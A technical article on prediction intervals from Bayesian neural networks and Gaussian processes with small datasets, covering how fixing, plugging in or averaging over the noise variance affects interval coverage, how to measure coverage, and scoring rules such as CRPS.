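# Prediction intervals from Bayesian neural networks on small datasets, and whether learning the noise variance improves their coverage

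## What a prediction interval from a Bayesian model contains

A prediction interval is a range that should contain a new observation with a stated probability, such as 95%. Statisticians attach such intervals to regression models, which predict a number (the strength of a steel, the solubility of a molecule) from a set of inputs. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each one. A Gaussian process, which is also a Bayesian model, puts a probability distribution directly on functions. For each new input, either model gives a distribution for the observation, and a 95% interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

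Both are popular where data are expensive. Allec and Ziatdinov (2025), in *Active and Transfer Learning with Partially Bayesian Neural Networks*, predicted the fatigue strength of steel from 25 features. They began with a random 5% of 437 samples, about 22 training points, and used the model's uncertainty to choose each further sample. With so few points, the width of an interval depends heavily on how much measurement noise the model assumes. The modeller can set that amount in advance or learn it from the data. Learning it may not give better intervals, because the same 22 points must then be used to estimate both the shape of the curve and the size of the noise.

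### The regression model

Suppose a laboratory has 20 measurements, each pairing an input x with an observed value y. The standard model is

y = f(x) + ε, with ε ~ N(0, σ²).

The function f is unknown. The noise ε is Gaussian with mean zero and independent across measurements. Its variance σ² is the noise variance, and σ is the noise standard deviation. In the examples below, the noise is homoscedastic, meaning its variance is the same at every input. We use σ = 0.2, so σ² = 0.04.

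Bayesian inference begins with a prior, a distribution over the network's weights w (or over functions) that expresses what is plausible before any data arrive. The likelihood is the probability of the 20 measurements for given weights. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution of the weights given the data D. In the notation of Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*:

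p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D).

The denominator p(D) is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data after integrating out the weights. It does not affect the shape of the posterior for w, but it matters when one uses the data to choose the hyperparameters, the few numbers that set the prior and the noise. Each possible set of weights gives a distribution for the new observation y∗ at input x∗, and the predictive distribution is the average of these distributions, weighted by the posterior probability of the weights.

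The noise variance affects how the curve is fitted. If σ = 0.2, a curve that misses a measurement by 0.4 is two standard deviations off, and the likelihood is 0.14 times its value for an exact match. If σ = 0.05, the same miss is eight standard deviations, and the factor is about 10⁻¹⁴. A small σ therefore forces the curve through the points, while a large σ lets it pass smoothly between them.

### Prediction with a Gaussian process

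Under a Gaussian process prior, the values of f at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. A kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the function values at two inputs. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, which in its simplest form is exp(−d²/2) for inputs a distance d apart, so that nearby inputs have similar function values and distant ones are nearly unrelated. In *Regression*, the second chapter of their 2006 textbook on Gaussian processes, Rasmussen and Williams derive the prediction in closed form:

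mean of f(x∗) = k∗ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance of f(x∗) = k(x∗, x∗) − k∗ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k∗

Here K is the 20 × 20 matrix of covariances between training inputs, k∗ is the vector of covariances between the new input and each training input, I is the identity matrix, and y holds the measurements. The first term of the variance, k(x∗, x∗), is the prior variance, and the second is the amount by which the training data reduce it. Adding σ² to this variance gives the variance of a noisy measurement instead of the function itself.

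With a single training point the matrices shrink to ordinary numbers. Take the kernel above, σ² = 0.04 and one measurement, y = 1.2:

| Distance from the training input | Predicted mean | Variance of the function | Variance of a new observation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.15 | 0.038 | 0.078 | ± 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 0.251 | 0.291 | ± 1.06 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.040 | ± 2.00 |

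Close to the measurement, noise makes up half of the predictive variance. Three units away, noise makes up very little of it, because the prediction has returned to the prior.

The measurements y appear only in the formula for the mean, not in the one for the variance. If the 20 points scatter around the curve far more than σ = 0.2 allows, the interval therefore stays the same width. The misfit can change the width only through the hyperparameters. Gramacy also notes in *Gaussian Process Regression*, a chapter of a book on statistical stand-ins for computer simulations, that the measured values start to affect the predictive variance once the modeller estimates a variance from them. This is probably the best simple argument for learning σ².

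### Prediction with a Bayesian neural network

For a neural network the average over the posterior has no closed form. Allec and Ziatdinov write the network's output as g(x; θ), where θ stands for all the weights, and give both the weights and σ a prior. The predictive distribution is then an integral over both:

p(y∗ | x∗, D) = ∫∫ p(y∗ | x∗, θ, σ) p(θ, σ | D) dθ dσ.

Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms approximate the predictive distribution by stepping through the space of weights, visiting each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Each step supplies one sampled network θᵢ and one noise level σᵢ. For each pair, an artificial observation is drawn from a Gaussian whose mean is the network's output g(x∗; θᵢ) and whose variance is σᵢ². The average of the outputs is the prediction, and the spread of the artificial observations around it is the predictive variance. Other approximations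 need less computation, but they can change coverage a good deal.

Neal (1994) showed that a network with one hidden layer and random Gaussian weights tends to a Gaussian process as the number of hidden units goes to infinity. The output is a sum of many small independent contributions, one from each hidden unit, so the central limit theorem makes it Gaussian. The variance of the output weights has to shrink in inverse proportion to the width of the layer (*Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*, 2020). According to *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), these weights need not be Gaussian if they share a bounded variance that scales this way and the activation function is also bounded. Lee and colleagues extended the limit to deep networks in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) and used it for exact Bayesian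 regression, with the matrix formulas above in place of sampled weights. A network with 50 hidden units only approximates the limit, but the exact formulas are still a useful guide to how its intervals should look.

### Splitting the variance

The predictive variance has two parts. If μ(x; θ) is the mean that a network with weights θ predicts, the law of total variance gives

Var[y∗ | x∗] = E[σ²] + Var[μ(x∗; θ)],

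with the expectation and the variance on the right taken over the posterior. To see why, write the gap between a new observation and the overall prediction as two steps: from the observation to the mean of one sampled network, and from there to the average of all the networks. The first step is pure noise with mean zero whatever the weights are, so the two steps are uncorrelated and their variances add.

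The first term is the noise variance, also called aleatoric uncertainty. The second is function uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty. Depeweg and colleagues applied this split to Bayesian networks in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017), and it has since become routine. When the noise variance is the same for every input, as in the experiments of *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025), all the variation in width between inputs comes from the second term.

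A small example shows the arithmetic. Suppose five networks sampled from the posterior predict 0.95, 1.10, 1.15, 1.25 and 1.30 at some new input.

- The mean is 1.15.
- The squared deviations from it average 0.015, which estimates the function uncertainty.
- Adding σ² = 0.04 gives a total variance of 0.055, or a standard deviation of 0.235.
- A 95% interval reaches 1.96 standard deviations either way: 1.15 ± 0.46, or 0.69 to 1.61.

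Five samples are too few for real work, though the calculation is the same with five thousand. The usual small-sample correction, dividing by four instead of five, would alone raise the function uncertainty to 0.019.

### An interval for the function and an interval for an observation

Leaving out σ² gives an interval for the true function value f(x∗), 1.15 ± 0.24, or 0.91 to 1.39. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2022) calls a range for f(x∗) a confidence interval and reserves "prediction interval" for a range that should cover a new observation. Other papers use the terms more loosely. For example, Allec and Ziatdinov report "confidence interval coverage" but count how many observations fall inside the interval.

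Mistaking the function interval for a prediction interval overstates how many new observations it will contain. Suppose the model is right in every respect, so that new observations at this input have a standard deviation of 0.235 around 1.15. The 95% function interval, 0.91 to 1.39, extends only 1.02 standard deviations either side of the mean and contains 69% of new observations. More data make the error worse, because the function interval keeps shrinking while the noise stays the same. If the variance from function uncertainty falls from 0.015 to 0.004, coverage drops to 45%.

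The spread of several networks' outputs looks like an error bar, so it is easy to mistake for a full prediction interval. In *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures* (2020), the 95% prediction interval for an ensemble runs from the 2.5% to the 97.5% quantile of the outputs of 40 plain networks. If those outputs are predicted means, as in ordinary regression networks, the interval includes function uncertainty but no noise term. For noisy data, the observed value should then fall inside the interval less than 95% of the time, even if the 40 networks describe the function uncertainty perfectly.

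The opposite problem, in which an overestimated noise variance makes up for a posterior that is too narrow, is harder to spot. Suppose a model puts function uncertainty at 0.005 when it is really 0.015, and noise variance at 0.05 when it is really 0.04. The total is still 0.055, so the prediction interval still covers 95% of new observations at this input, but the model's 95% interval for the function covers the true value only 74% of the time. Sluijterman and colleagues warned in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* (2021) that good predictive uncertainty on a test set doesn't guarantee correct intervals for the function. The two errors cancel only where they are the same size, so further from the training data, where function uncertainty grows, the total would be too small.

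### Nominal level, coverage and calibration

The nominal level is the stated probability that an interval contains a new observation, here 95%. Coverage is the share of new observations that fall inside their intervals. If 170 of 200 test points do, coverage is 85% and the intervals are too narrow. If 199 do, the intervals are probably too wide. Allec and Ziatdinov regard this as the lesser fault in practice, because intervals that are too narrow have worse consequences.

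A calibrated model's intervals have the right coverage at every level, so half of new observations fall inside its 50% intervals, 80% inside its 80% intervals and so on. In the five-network example, the 50% interval is 1.15 ± 0.16. A model can have the right coverage at 95% but not at 50%, for example if the real noise has heavier tails than a Gaussian.

A 95% Bayesian prediction interval contains 95% of the posterior predictive probability, but it is not guaranteed to cover 95% of new observations. Its coverage depends on how good the prior, the noise model and the approximation to the posterior are. Sluijterman and colleagues use the frequentist standard, which is how often the interval would contain the new observation if the whole experiment were repeated many times, including collecting the data, training the network and building the interval. They add that it is common to judge Bayesian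 methods this way too. Coverage on a single test set is a rougher check, and it is rather noisy when the set has few points.

### Three treatments of the noise variance

With a fixed noise variance, the modeller sets σ² before fitting and never updates it. This makes sense if a laboratory has measured one specimen many times and knows how much the readings vary. Often, though, the value is a default or a guess, and a bad guess makes the interval too wide or too narrow. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, set σ to ten times its true value in a Gaussian process with 100 training points, and most test points lay much closer to the predicted mean than the predictive variance implied.

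In the **plug-in** approach, the modeller estimates a single noise variance from the data and then treats it as known. The simplest estimate is the mean squared residual on the training set, which *Sparse Deep Learning* (2021) uses in its intervals. Another is the value that maximises the marginal likelihood. Gramacy used this method on 16 noisy measurements of a sine curve, two at each of eight inputs. The estimated noise standard deviation was 1.236 and the true value was 1, so the variance estimate was 53% too high, although Gramacy describes the result as close.

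When the noise level is **averaged**, the modeller gives σ a prior and averages predictions over its whole posterior, as in the double integral above. Allec and Ziatdinov use a half-normal prior, the positive half of a bell curve. If the five sampled networks have noise levels of 0.15, 0.18, 0.20, 0.22 and 0.30, the average of their squares is 0.047, while plugging in the middle value would give 0.040. The high values raise the average, so the interval is somewhat wider than with a plug-in estimate, and the predictive distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian. Gramacy notes that, strictly, estimating a variance turns the Gaussian prediction into a Student-t distribution, but that the difference does not matter with enough data.

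"Learning the noise variance" can mean either a plug-in estimate or averaging, and on small datasets the two can give noticeably different intervals.

### Why scarce data make both terms matter

With 20,000 points spread over the same range of inputs, most of this would matter little in practice. Function uncertainty is largest where training data are sparse and shrinks as observations accumulate, as *Multivariate Bayesian Last Layer for Regression with Uncertainty Quantification and Decomposition* (2024) derives for Bayesian regression. The interval would be very nearly ±1.96σ, and the data would determine σ to within about 1%.

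With 20 points, it isn't safe to ignore either function uncertainty or noise. In the five-network example, function uncertainty is 27% of the total variance, and an interval built from the noise alone would cover about 90% of new observations. At an input further from the data, with function uncertainty of 0.2, it would cover 58%. The noise variance is also poorly known. Even if we knew the true curve, and therefore the 20 errors, an estimate of σ² from them would have a standard error of about 32% (the square root of 2/20).

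In practice the curve is unknown, and the same scatter can be treated as signal or as noise. Rasmussen and Williams show this with data from a Gaussian process whose noise standard deviation was 0.1 and whose length-scale, roughly the distance over which the function can change appreciably, was 1. They fixed the length-scale at a wrong value and estimated the noise and signal variances by maximising the marginal likelihood. With a length-scale of 0.3, the estimated noise standard deviation fell to 0.00005, and the fitted function bent sharply to fit two neighbouring points that differed only by noise. With a length-scale of 3, the noise estimate rose to 0.89, and the fit was a slow curve with large noise around it. The marginal likelihood was clearly highest for the true length-scale, though the comparison was made easier by data that came from exactly the kind of process the model assumed.

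## Measuring coverage when data are few

A laboratory with 100 measurements can fit the same network with a fixed noise variance and with a learned one. To compare the two sets of prediction intervals, it has to estimate their coverage from those same 100 measurements. The error in that estimate can easily be larger than the difference in coverage between the two models.

### Three kinds of coverage

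Coverage is a probability, so its value depends on what varies from one repetition to the next. Staber and Da Veiga (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian neural networks and evaluation metrics for regression tasks*, distinguish three versions. Here, C(x∗) denotes the interval that a model trained on the data D gives at input x∗.

- Coverage for one training set is P(y∗ ∈ C(x∗) | D). The training data stay the same and only the test point varies.
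- Average coverage is P(y∗ ∈ C(x∗)), where both the training data and the test point vary.
- Coverage at a given input is P(y∗ ∈ C(x∗) | x∗ = x). The input stays the same while the training data and the new observation vary.

Coverage can be pictured as a table with one row for each possible training set and one column for each test input. Each cell holds the probability that the interval contains a new observation. The mean of a row is the coverage for one training set, the mean of a column is the coverage at one input, and the mean of the whole table is the average coverage.

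Coverage can be good on average but poor at particular inputs. Suppose the noise standard deviation is 0.1 for half of the inputs and 0.3 for the other half, and a model that knows the true curve gives a 95% interval of ±0.49 everywhere. Coverage is almost 100% in the low-noise half and about 90% in the high-noise half, so the average is about 95%.

An ordinary test set estimates coverage for only one training set. To see how much coverage varies between training sets, Staber and Da Veiga generated 500 independent training sets from each of several known functions. One method they tested was stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which samples weights by adding random noise to the steps of gradient descent. On one of the functions, its average coverage and its coverage at individual inputs both fell well short of the target. However, its coverage for a single training set varied widely and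 had a substantial chance of being close to the target. If it was close, a researcher with only that training set would have concluded that the method was well calibrated.

Real data seldom come with 500 training sets, so Staber and Da Veiga suggest the bootstrap, which refits the model on resamples drawn with replacement from the one available set. This is a reasonable substitute, but a resample of a 100-point set contains only about 63 distinct points, so each refitted model is trained on less information than the original.

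### Why Bayesian intervals are right on average over the prior

Bayesian intervals have one exact guarantee. If a simulation repeatedly draws weights w from the model's prior, then training data and a new observation from the likelihood, the 95% prediction intervals will contain the new observation 95% of the time over many repetitions, even with only two training points. Harris and Breheny (2025) prove this for intervals on parameters in *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals*, and the same steps work for a new observation.

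By construction, the interval C contains 95% of the posterior predictive probability, whatever the dataset D:

∫ P(y∗ ∈ C | w) p(w | D) dw = 0.95.

Coverage averaged over the prior is

∫∫ P(y∗ ∈ C | w) p(D | w) p(w) dD dw.

By Bayes' rule, p(D | w) p(w) equals p(w | D) p(D). Substituting this and integrating over w first gives 0.95 for every dataset, so the average over all datasets is also 0.95.

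If the noise variance σ² is unknown, the proof treats it as another unknown parameter alongside w. The guarantee therefore still holds when the interval averages over σ², provided the true σ² comes from its prior. With a fixed noise variance, the guarantee holds only if the fixed value is the true one. It no longer holds with a plug-in estimate, because the interval then contains 95% of the predictive probability for a single value of σ² rather than for the whole posterior.

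The guarantee also provides a way to check software. If intervals fail to cover 95% on data simulated from the model's own prior, the error must come from the posterior approximation or the code, not from the prior or the likelihood.

### What this does not promise for one true function

A laboratory studies one function, which may look nothing like a typical draw from the prior. Wasserman (2011), in *Frasian Inference*, illustrates the problem with two observations from a Gaussian with mean θ and variance 1, and a standard Gaussian prior for θ. The 95% prediction interval for a third observation is two thirds of the sample mean, plus or minus 2.26. Its coverage is 96% if θ = 0, 92% if θ = 2 and 71% if θ = 5. Under the prior, the probability that θ is at least 5 away from zero is below one in a million, so such values barely affect coverage averaged over the prior. But if θ is 5, the interval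 contains the third observation in only 71% of repeated experiments.

The interval for θ itself does much worse, covering only 13% of the time at θ = 5. Noise in the new observation accounts for most of the prediction interval's width, which hides much of the error in the estimated mean.

*Optimal Compromise Between Incompatible Conditional Probability Distributions* (Muré, 2017) shows the same thing for Gaussian processes without noise. Even with the true hyperparameters, 95% intervals may not cover 95% of a single function's values. Values at neighbouring inputs are correlated, so if one interval misses, the intervals near it will probably miss too. In simulations with 30 training points and 500 random functions for each setting, average coverage was 95% with the true hyperparameters, 94% to 95% after averaging over their posterior, and 88% to 90% with maximum-likelihood plug-in estimates.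 For one fixed function in ten dimensions, with 100 training points, averaging over the posterior gave coverage between 80% and 93%, depending on the layout of the training inputs.

More data bring coverage closer to the nominal level. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) cites a 1966 theorem by Hartigan that, for a model with a single parameter, coverage at any fixed true value differs from the nominal level by at most a constant divided by the number of observations. This gives little assurance for a network with several thousand weights and only 50 observations.

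Statisticians disagree about whether Bayesian intervals should have to meet this standard. In *Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?* (2011), Fraser argues that Bayesian intervals can contain the true value at a rate quite different from their stated one, and that the posterior can then be judged wrong. Wasserman agrees that anyone who uses Bayesian methods should study how often they are right. In *Discussion of "Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?"* (2011), Robert replies that a Bayesian interval is correct relative to its posterior and was never meant to contain the true value at a particular rate. *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician* takes a middle position, proposing that statisticians build procedures with Bayesian models and then evaluate them by frequentist methods in situations more general than the model assumed.

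The middle position seems right for prediction. Robert's argument is about parameters, which nobody observes, whereas a prediction interval is about a measurement that someone will eventually make. A user who relies on hundreds of 95% intervals will want about 95% of them to contain the measured value. Robert's point still matters for diagnosis, because poor coverage may come from a prior that doesn't suit the function, even when the computation is perfect.

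### Sampling error in a coverage estimate

With m independent test points and true coverage c, the number of points inside their intervals has a binomial distribution. The standard error of the observed coverage is

√(c(1 − c)/m).

At c = 0.95 this is 5.6 percentage points with 15 test points, 2.2 with 100 and 1 with 475.

Fifteen test points are close to useless for measuring coverage. The measured coverage can only be 100%, 93%, 87% and so on. A method with true coverage of 95% has a 46% chance of covering all 15 points. A method with true coverage of 85% still covers at least 14 about a third of the time, so its coverage can look adequate.

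The formula describes the error in estimating coverage for one training set. It leaves out the variation between training sets, so a very large test set would not have prevented the mistake in Staber and Da Veiga's example.

### Why repeated random splits are not independent

A common remedy is to split the data at random many times and average the results. For example, *Correctness and Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian TSK Fuzzy Regression* (Xiao, 2026) used 30 random splits of 768 simulated buildings, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. This gives about 4,620 test predictions but only 768 distinct observations. Treating all the predictions as independent would give a standard error of 0.3 percentage points for coverage, whereas even 768 independent test points would give 0.8.

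The training sets also overlap. With 100 observations and training sets of 80, any two training sets share at least 60 observations, and 64 on average. An unusual observation will tend to fall outside its interval whenever it is in a test set.

If each split's result has variance s² and any two results have correlation ρ, the variance of the mean over R splits is

s²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/R].

With ρ = 0.3 and R = 30, the true standard error is 3.1 times what the usual formula for independent results would give. Using more splits shrinks the second term by averaging out the effect of how the data were divided, but the variance cannot fall below ρs² because every split reuses the same 100 observations.

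### Width and scores

A model can have good coverage even if its intervals are too wide to be useful. For example, it could ignore the inputs and always predict the middle 95% of the training observations, which would give coverage close to 95%. Less extreme cases occur in practice. On the heating loads of the simulated buildings, Xiao's Bayesian fuzzy model, a weighted blend of linear regressions, had coverage of 94.0% with a mean interval width of 8.16, while a Gaussian process had coverage of 93.1% with a mean width of 1.75. The fuzzy model had slightly better coverage, but its intervals were more than four times as wide.

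The five-network example from the previous section can illustrate the other measures. Its predictive distribution has mean 1.15 and standard deviation 0.235, and its 95% interval runs from 0.69 to 1.61. Suppose the new observation is either 1.40, inside the interval, or 1.75, outside it.

Width is the upper limit minus the lower limit, here 0.92. It doesn't depend on the observation, so it means little without coverage.

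The interval score adds a penalty for misses. For a 95% interval, the penalty is 40 times the distance from the observation to the nearer limit (in general 2/α, where 1 − α is the nominal level). The score is 0.92 for the observation at 1.40 and 0.92 + 40 × 0.14 = 6.52 for the one at 1.75. The factor of 40 makes the expected score lowest when the limits are the true 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles. For Gaussian observations, in units of their true standard deviation:

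| Interval | Coverage | Width | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ± 1 | 68% | 2.00 | 8.67 |
| ± 1.96 | 95% | 3.92 | 4.68 |
| ± 3 | 99.7% | 6.00 | 6.03 |

The interval that is too wide scores worse than the correct one, but better than the one that is too narrow.

CRPS compares the whole predictive distribution with the observation. If F(t) is the predicted probability of a value up to t, CRPS is the integral over t of (F(t) − 1[t ≥ y])², where the bracket is 1 once t reaches the observation y and 0 before. For a Gaussian prediction with standard deviation s, and an observation z standard deviations from the mean, this becomes

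s[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π],

where z is taken as positive and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of a standard Gaussian. It comes to 0.15 for the observation at 1.40 and 0.47 for the one at 1.75, in the same units as the data. For a prediction with no spread at all, CRPS is simply the absolute error, which would be 0.25 and 0.60.

Negative log-likelihood is minus the logarithm of the predicted density at the observation. For a Gaussian it equals ½ log(2πs²) + z²/2, which gives 0.04 for the observation at 1.40 and 2.73 for the one at 1.75. It rises sharply when the model is overconfident. If the predicted standard deviation had been 0.05 instead of 0.235, the observation at 1.75 would have scored 69.9, while its CRPS would have risen only from 0.47 to 0.57. One such point can dominate the average over a small test set.

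A calibration curve plots coverage against the nominal level for many levels. Suppose ten test observations lie 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.5, 2.1 and 2.6 predictive standard deviations from their predicted means. A 50% interval extends 0.67 standard deviations either side of the mean and contains four of them. An 80% interval extends 1.28 and contains seven, and a 95% interval contains eight. Coverage is therefore 40%, 70% and 80%, which puts the curve below the diagonal at all three levels and suggests that the intervals are too narrow. With only ten observations, however, the standard error of the coverage at the 50% level is 16 percentage points, which is larger than the 10-point shortfall there.

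### Six methods on small training sets

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied these problems most directly, in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*. They compared six methods on one synthetic and four real regression datasets, with training sets of 30, 50, 100, 200 and 500 points where the data allowed. For each size, they drew 50 random training sets from a pool, trained every method from scratch on each one, and tested it on the same held-out 30% of the data. All the networks had two hidden layers of 64 units and predicted both a mean and a noise variance for each input. The nominal coverage was 90%.

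These are the results on the synthetic data with 50 training points:

| Method | Mean coverage | Standard deviation of coverage | Mean width | Mean CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.0% | 0.1 points | 0.00 | 0.277 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 68.9% | 4.7 points | 0.65 | 0.192 |
| Deep ensemble | 58.3% | 4.6 points | 0.57 | 0.206 |
| SWAG | 89.3% | 16.9 points | 5.83 | 1.287 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 56.9% | 3.9 points | 0.49 | 0.202 |
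| Conformal prediction | 92.8% | 5.4 points | 1.68 | 0.240 |

Monte Carlo dropout repeats the prediction with different random units switched off each time, and a deep ensemble combines several separately trained networks. SWAG fits a Gaussian to weights collected late in training, while Bayes by Backprop learns a separate distribution for each weight. Conformal prediction sets the interval width from the errors on held-out points.

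SWAG has the mean coverage closest to 90%, but by far the worst CRPS. Its intervals are about nine times as wide as those of Monte Carlo dropout, and its coverage for a single training set can fall almost anywhere between 0 and 100%. These figures exclude the 12% of SWAG runs that failed to converge. The single network's intervals, by contrast, were so narrow that they contained almost no test observations, because its plug-in estimate of the noise variance, learned from the training points, collapsed towards zero.

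The test set never changed, so all the variation in coverage comes from the choice of training points and the randomness of training. For Monte Carlo dropout, a single training set could plausibly have given coverage anywhere from 60% to 78%. A new test set of the same size, 360 points, would have added a binomial standard error of about 2.4 percentage points.

To compare methods, Zhan and colleagues modelled each score as the sum of a mean for the method, an effect shared by all methods trained on the same draw, and random variation whose size differs between methods. The fitted model gives a probability that one method has a lower mean CRPS than another. For Monte Carlo dropout against the deep ensemble, the probabilities that dropout is better were:

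| Training points | Synthetic | Energy | Concrete | Kin8nm | Yacht |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 1.00 | – |
| 500 | 1.00 | – | 0.95 | 1.00 | – |

The ranking reverses between 30 and 50 points on the synthetic data, and between 100 and 200 on Energy, a dataset of simulated buildings. On Concrete, which records the strength of concrete mixes, the ranking is still unclear at 200 points. At 50 points, the rankings on Kin8nm (robot arm movements) and Yacht (the resistance of hulls) are clear but opposite.

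Some of these probabilities are probably too confident, because draws from a limited pool overlap. Any two draws of 500 training points from the synthetic pool of 840 share at least 160 points, and about 300 on average. Draws of 50 points share only about three on average, so overlap affects the results for small training sets less.

The probability concerns the mean over many training sets, but a laboratory has only one, so a new experiment could give a different ranking even when the probability is near 1. Zhan and colleagues therefore calculate a minimum detectable difference, the gap in true means at which the better method would come out ahead in a new experiment 80% of the time. It is 0.84 times the standard deviation of the difference in a new experiment, which includes both the uncertainty about the means and the variation between draws. For dropout against the ensemble on 50 synthetic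 points, the minimum detectable difference was 0.021. The observed gap was 0.015, so dropout would have come out ahead in only 72% of repeats. Reaching 80% took 200 training points, even though coming out ahead once is a much weaker requirement than statistical significance.

Zhan and colleagues recommend CRPS over negative log-likelihood because it varies less between training sets. For dropout with 30 points, the standard deviation was 18% of the mean for CRPS and 80% for negative log-likelihood. The single network's negative log-likelihood exceeded a million unless they imposed a minimum standard deviation. This is a good reason to prefer CRPS as the main score, but negative log-likelihood can be more informative. With 50 synthetic points, dropout and the ensemble differed by about 0.6 combined standard deviations in CRPS and by 1.9 in negative log-likelihood, which is more sensitive to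 the ensemble's overconfidence.

CRPS and the interval score did not always rank the six methods in the same order either. Zhan and colleagues measured agreement between the two rankings on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). The median was about 0.58 with 30 training points and 0.75 with 500.

On Concrete, coverage of conformal prediction fell from 93% with 30 training points to 59% with 500. Conformal intervals should cover at least 90% of test points on average when training and test points come from the same distribution, so the held-out 30% probably differed from the training pool. If so, that difference also explains part of the other methods' low coverage on Concrete.

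### A protocol for about 100 points

With 100 observations, no single split leaves enough points for both training and testing. The following procedure uses every observation for both and is suitable for comparing fixed and learned noise variance.

1. Choose the nominal level, the main score and the noise treatments before looking at any test results. CRPS is a sensible main score, with the interval score beside it.

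2. Use ten-fold cross-validation. Divide the data at random into ten groups of ten, train on 90 points, predict the other ten, and rotate until every observation has one prediction. Repeat with five different shuffles, and give every method the same groups. Anything that uses the data, including rescaling and the choice of a fixed σ², must use only the 90 training points.

3. Report coverage at 50%, 80% and 95%, together with mean width and the scores. Calculate the standard error as if there were 100 test points, however many shuffles there are. At the three levels it is 5, 4 and 2.2 percentage points, and even these figures ignore the overlap between training sets. A true coverage of 85% will usually show up as a fault, but 92% will not.

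4. Compare methods observation by observation. For CRPS, average each observation's score over the shuffles, subtract one method's score from the other's, and use the spread of the 100 differences. For coverage, only the observations on which the methods disagree matter. Suppose that in one shuffle the learned noise variance covers 95 observations and the fixed one 90, with six covered only by the first and one only by the second. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven one time in eight, so a gain of five points is weak evidence.

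5. Look for uneven coverage by dividing the observations into two halves, for example by their distance from the nearest training point. The standard error in each half is about 3 points, so only large differences will be visible.

6. Simulate what the real data cannot show. Choose a few plausible functions and noise levels, generate 500 training sets of 100 points for each, and fit every method to all of them. One new observation per training set is enough to estimate average coverage to within about 1 point. Because the true function is known, the simulation can also measure the coverage of the function interval, and so expose a noise variance that is too large and makes up for function uncertainty that is too small. Finally, draw the functions and noise levels from the prior itself. A model that averages over its noise variance should then cover 95%, and if it doesn't, its posterior approximation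 needs attention before anyone interprets the results on real data.

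## Fixing or estimating the noise variance: an exact calculation

On real data, a laboratory can only estimate coverage, and with 100 measurements the estimate is rough. In linear regression with Gaussian noise, a formula gives the exact coverage for any number of measurements and any treatment of the noise variance σ². It shows how much coverage is lost by using a plug-in estimate of σ² with 10 or 50 measurements, and how much of that loss averaging over σ² recovers.

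### The two roles of σ²

The noise variance controls how closely the function follows the data, and it also widens the prediction interval. Changing σ in the single-measurement example from the first section shows both effects. The measurement is y = 1.2, the prior variance of the function is 1, and the prediction is at the same input as the measurement.

| Assumed σ | Predicted mean | Variance of the function | Variance of a new observation | 95% interval |
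|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.20 | 0.002 | 0.005 | ± 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 1.15 | 0.038 | 0.078 | ± 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.500 | 1.500 | ± 2.40 |

The predicted mean depends on the noise variance σ² and the prior variance only through their ratio. If both were 100 times larger, the mean would stay the same and the interval would be ten times as wide. A model can therefore predict the mean well and still give intervals that are too wide or too narrow.

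With plenty of data, uncertainty about the function becomes negligible, and the assumed noise variance affects only the interval's width. If the assumed noise standard deviation is k times the true one, a nominal 95% interval extends 1.96k true standard deviations on either side of the curve, and its coverage is 2Φ(1.96k) − 1.

| Assumed σ / true σ | Coverage | Expected interval score, in units of the true σ |
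|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 8.88 |
| 0.7 | 83% | 5.86 |
| 1 | 95% | 4.68 |
| 1.5 | 99.7% | 5.92 |

Underestimating σ changes coverage much more than overestimating it. Using half the true value lowers coverage by 28 percentage points, while using a value 50% too large raises it by less than five. By the interval score, a value 30% too small is about as bad as one 50% too large.

### Where a fixed value comes from

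Repeated measurements are the best source of a value for the noise variance. The usual variance estimate from r readings, with r − 1 in the denominator, is unbiased, although with ten readings its standard error is 47% of the true variance. The model's noise variance should cover all the scatter around f(x), but repeated readings usually miss some of it. Ten readings of one specimen on one afternoon, for example, leave out differences between specimens, batches and operators. The estimate therefore tends to be too small unless the laboratory repeats the whole experiment, starting with a new specimen.

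A noise estimate based on instrument error leaves out even more, but it can also be too large, because some data sheets give a maximum error instead of a standard deviation. If errors are uniformly distributed between −a and a, their standard deviation is 0.58a, so a modeller who enters a as σ overestimates the standard deviation by 73%.

The training error of an ordinary network is too small an estimate of the noise variance, because the network has fitted some of the noise. In linear regression with n measurements and p coefficients, the mean squared residual averages σ²(1 − p/n). For networks, *The Effective Number of Parameters* relates the expected gap between training and test error to the noise variance, the number of training points and an effective number of parameters, which usually differs from the actual number of parameters if the model is nonlinear or regularised. In the extreme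 case, a network that passes through every training point has zero training error.

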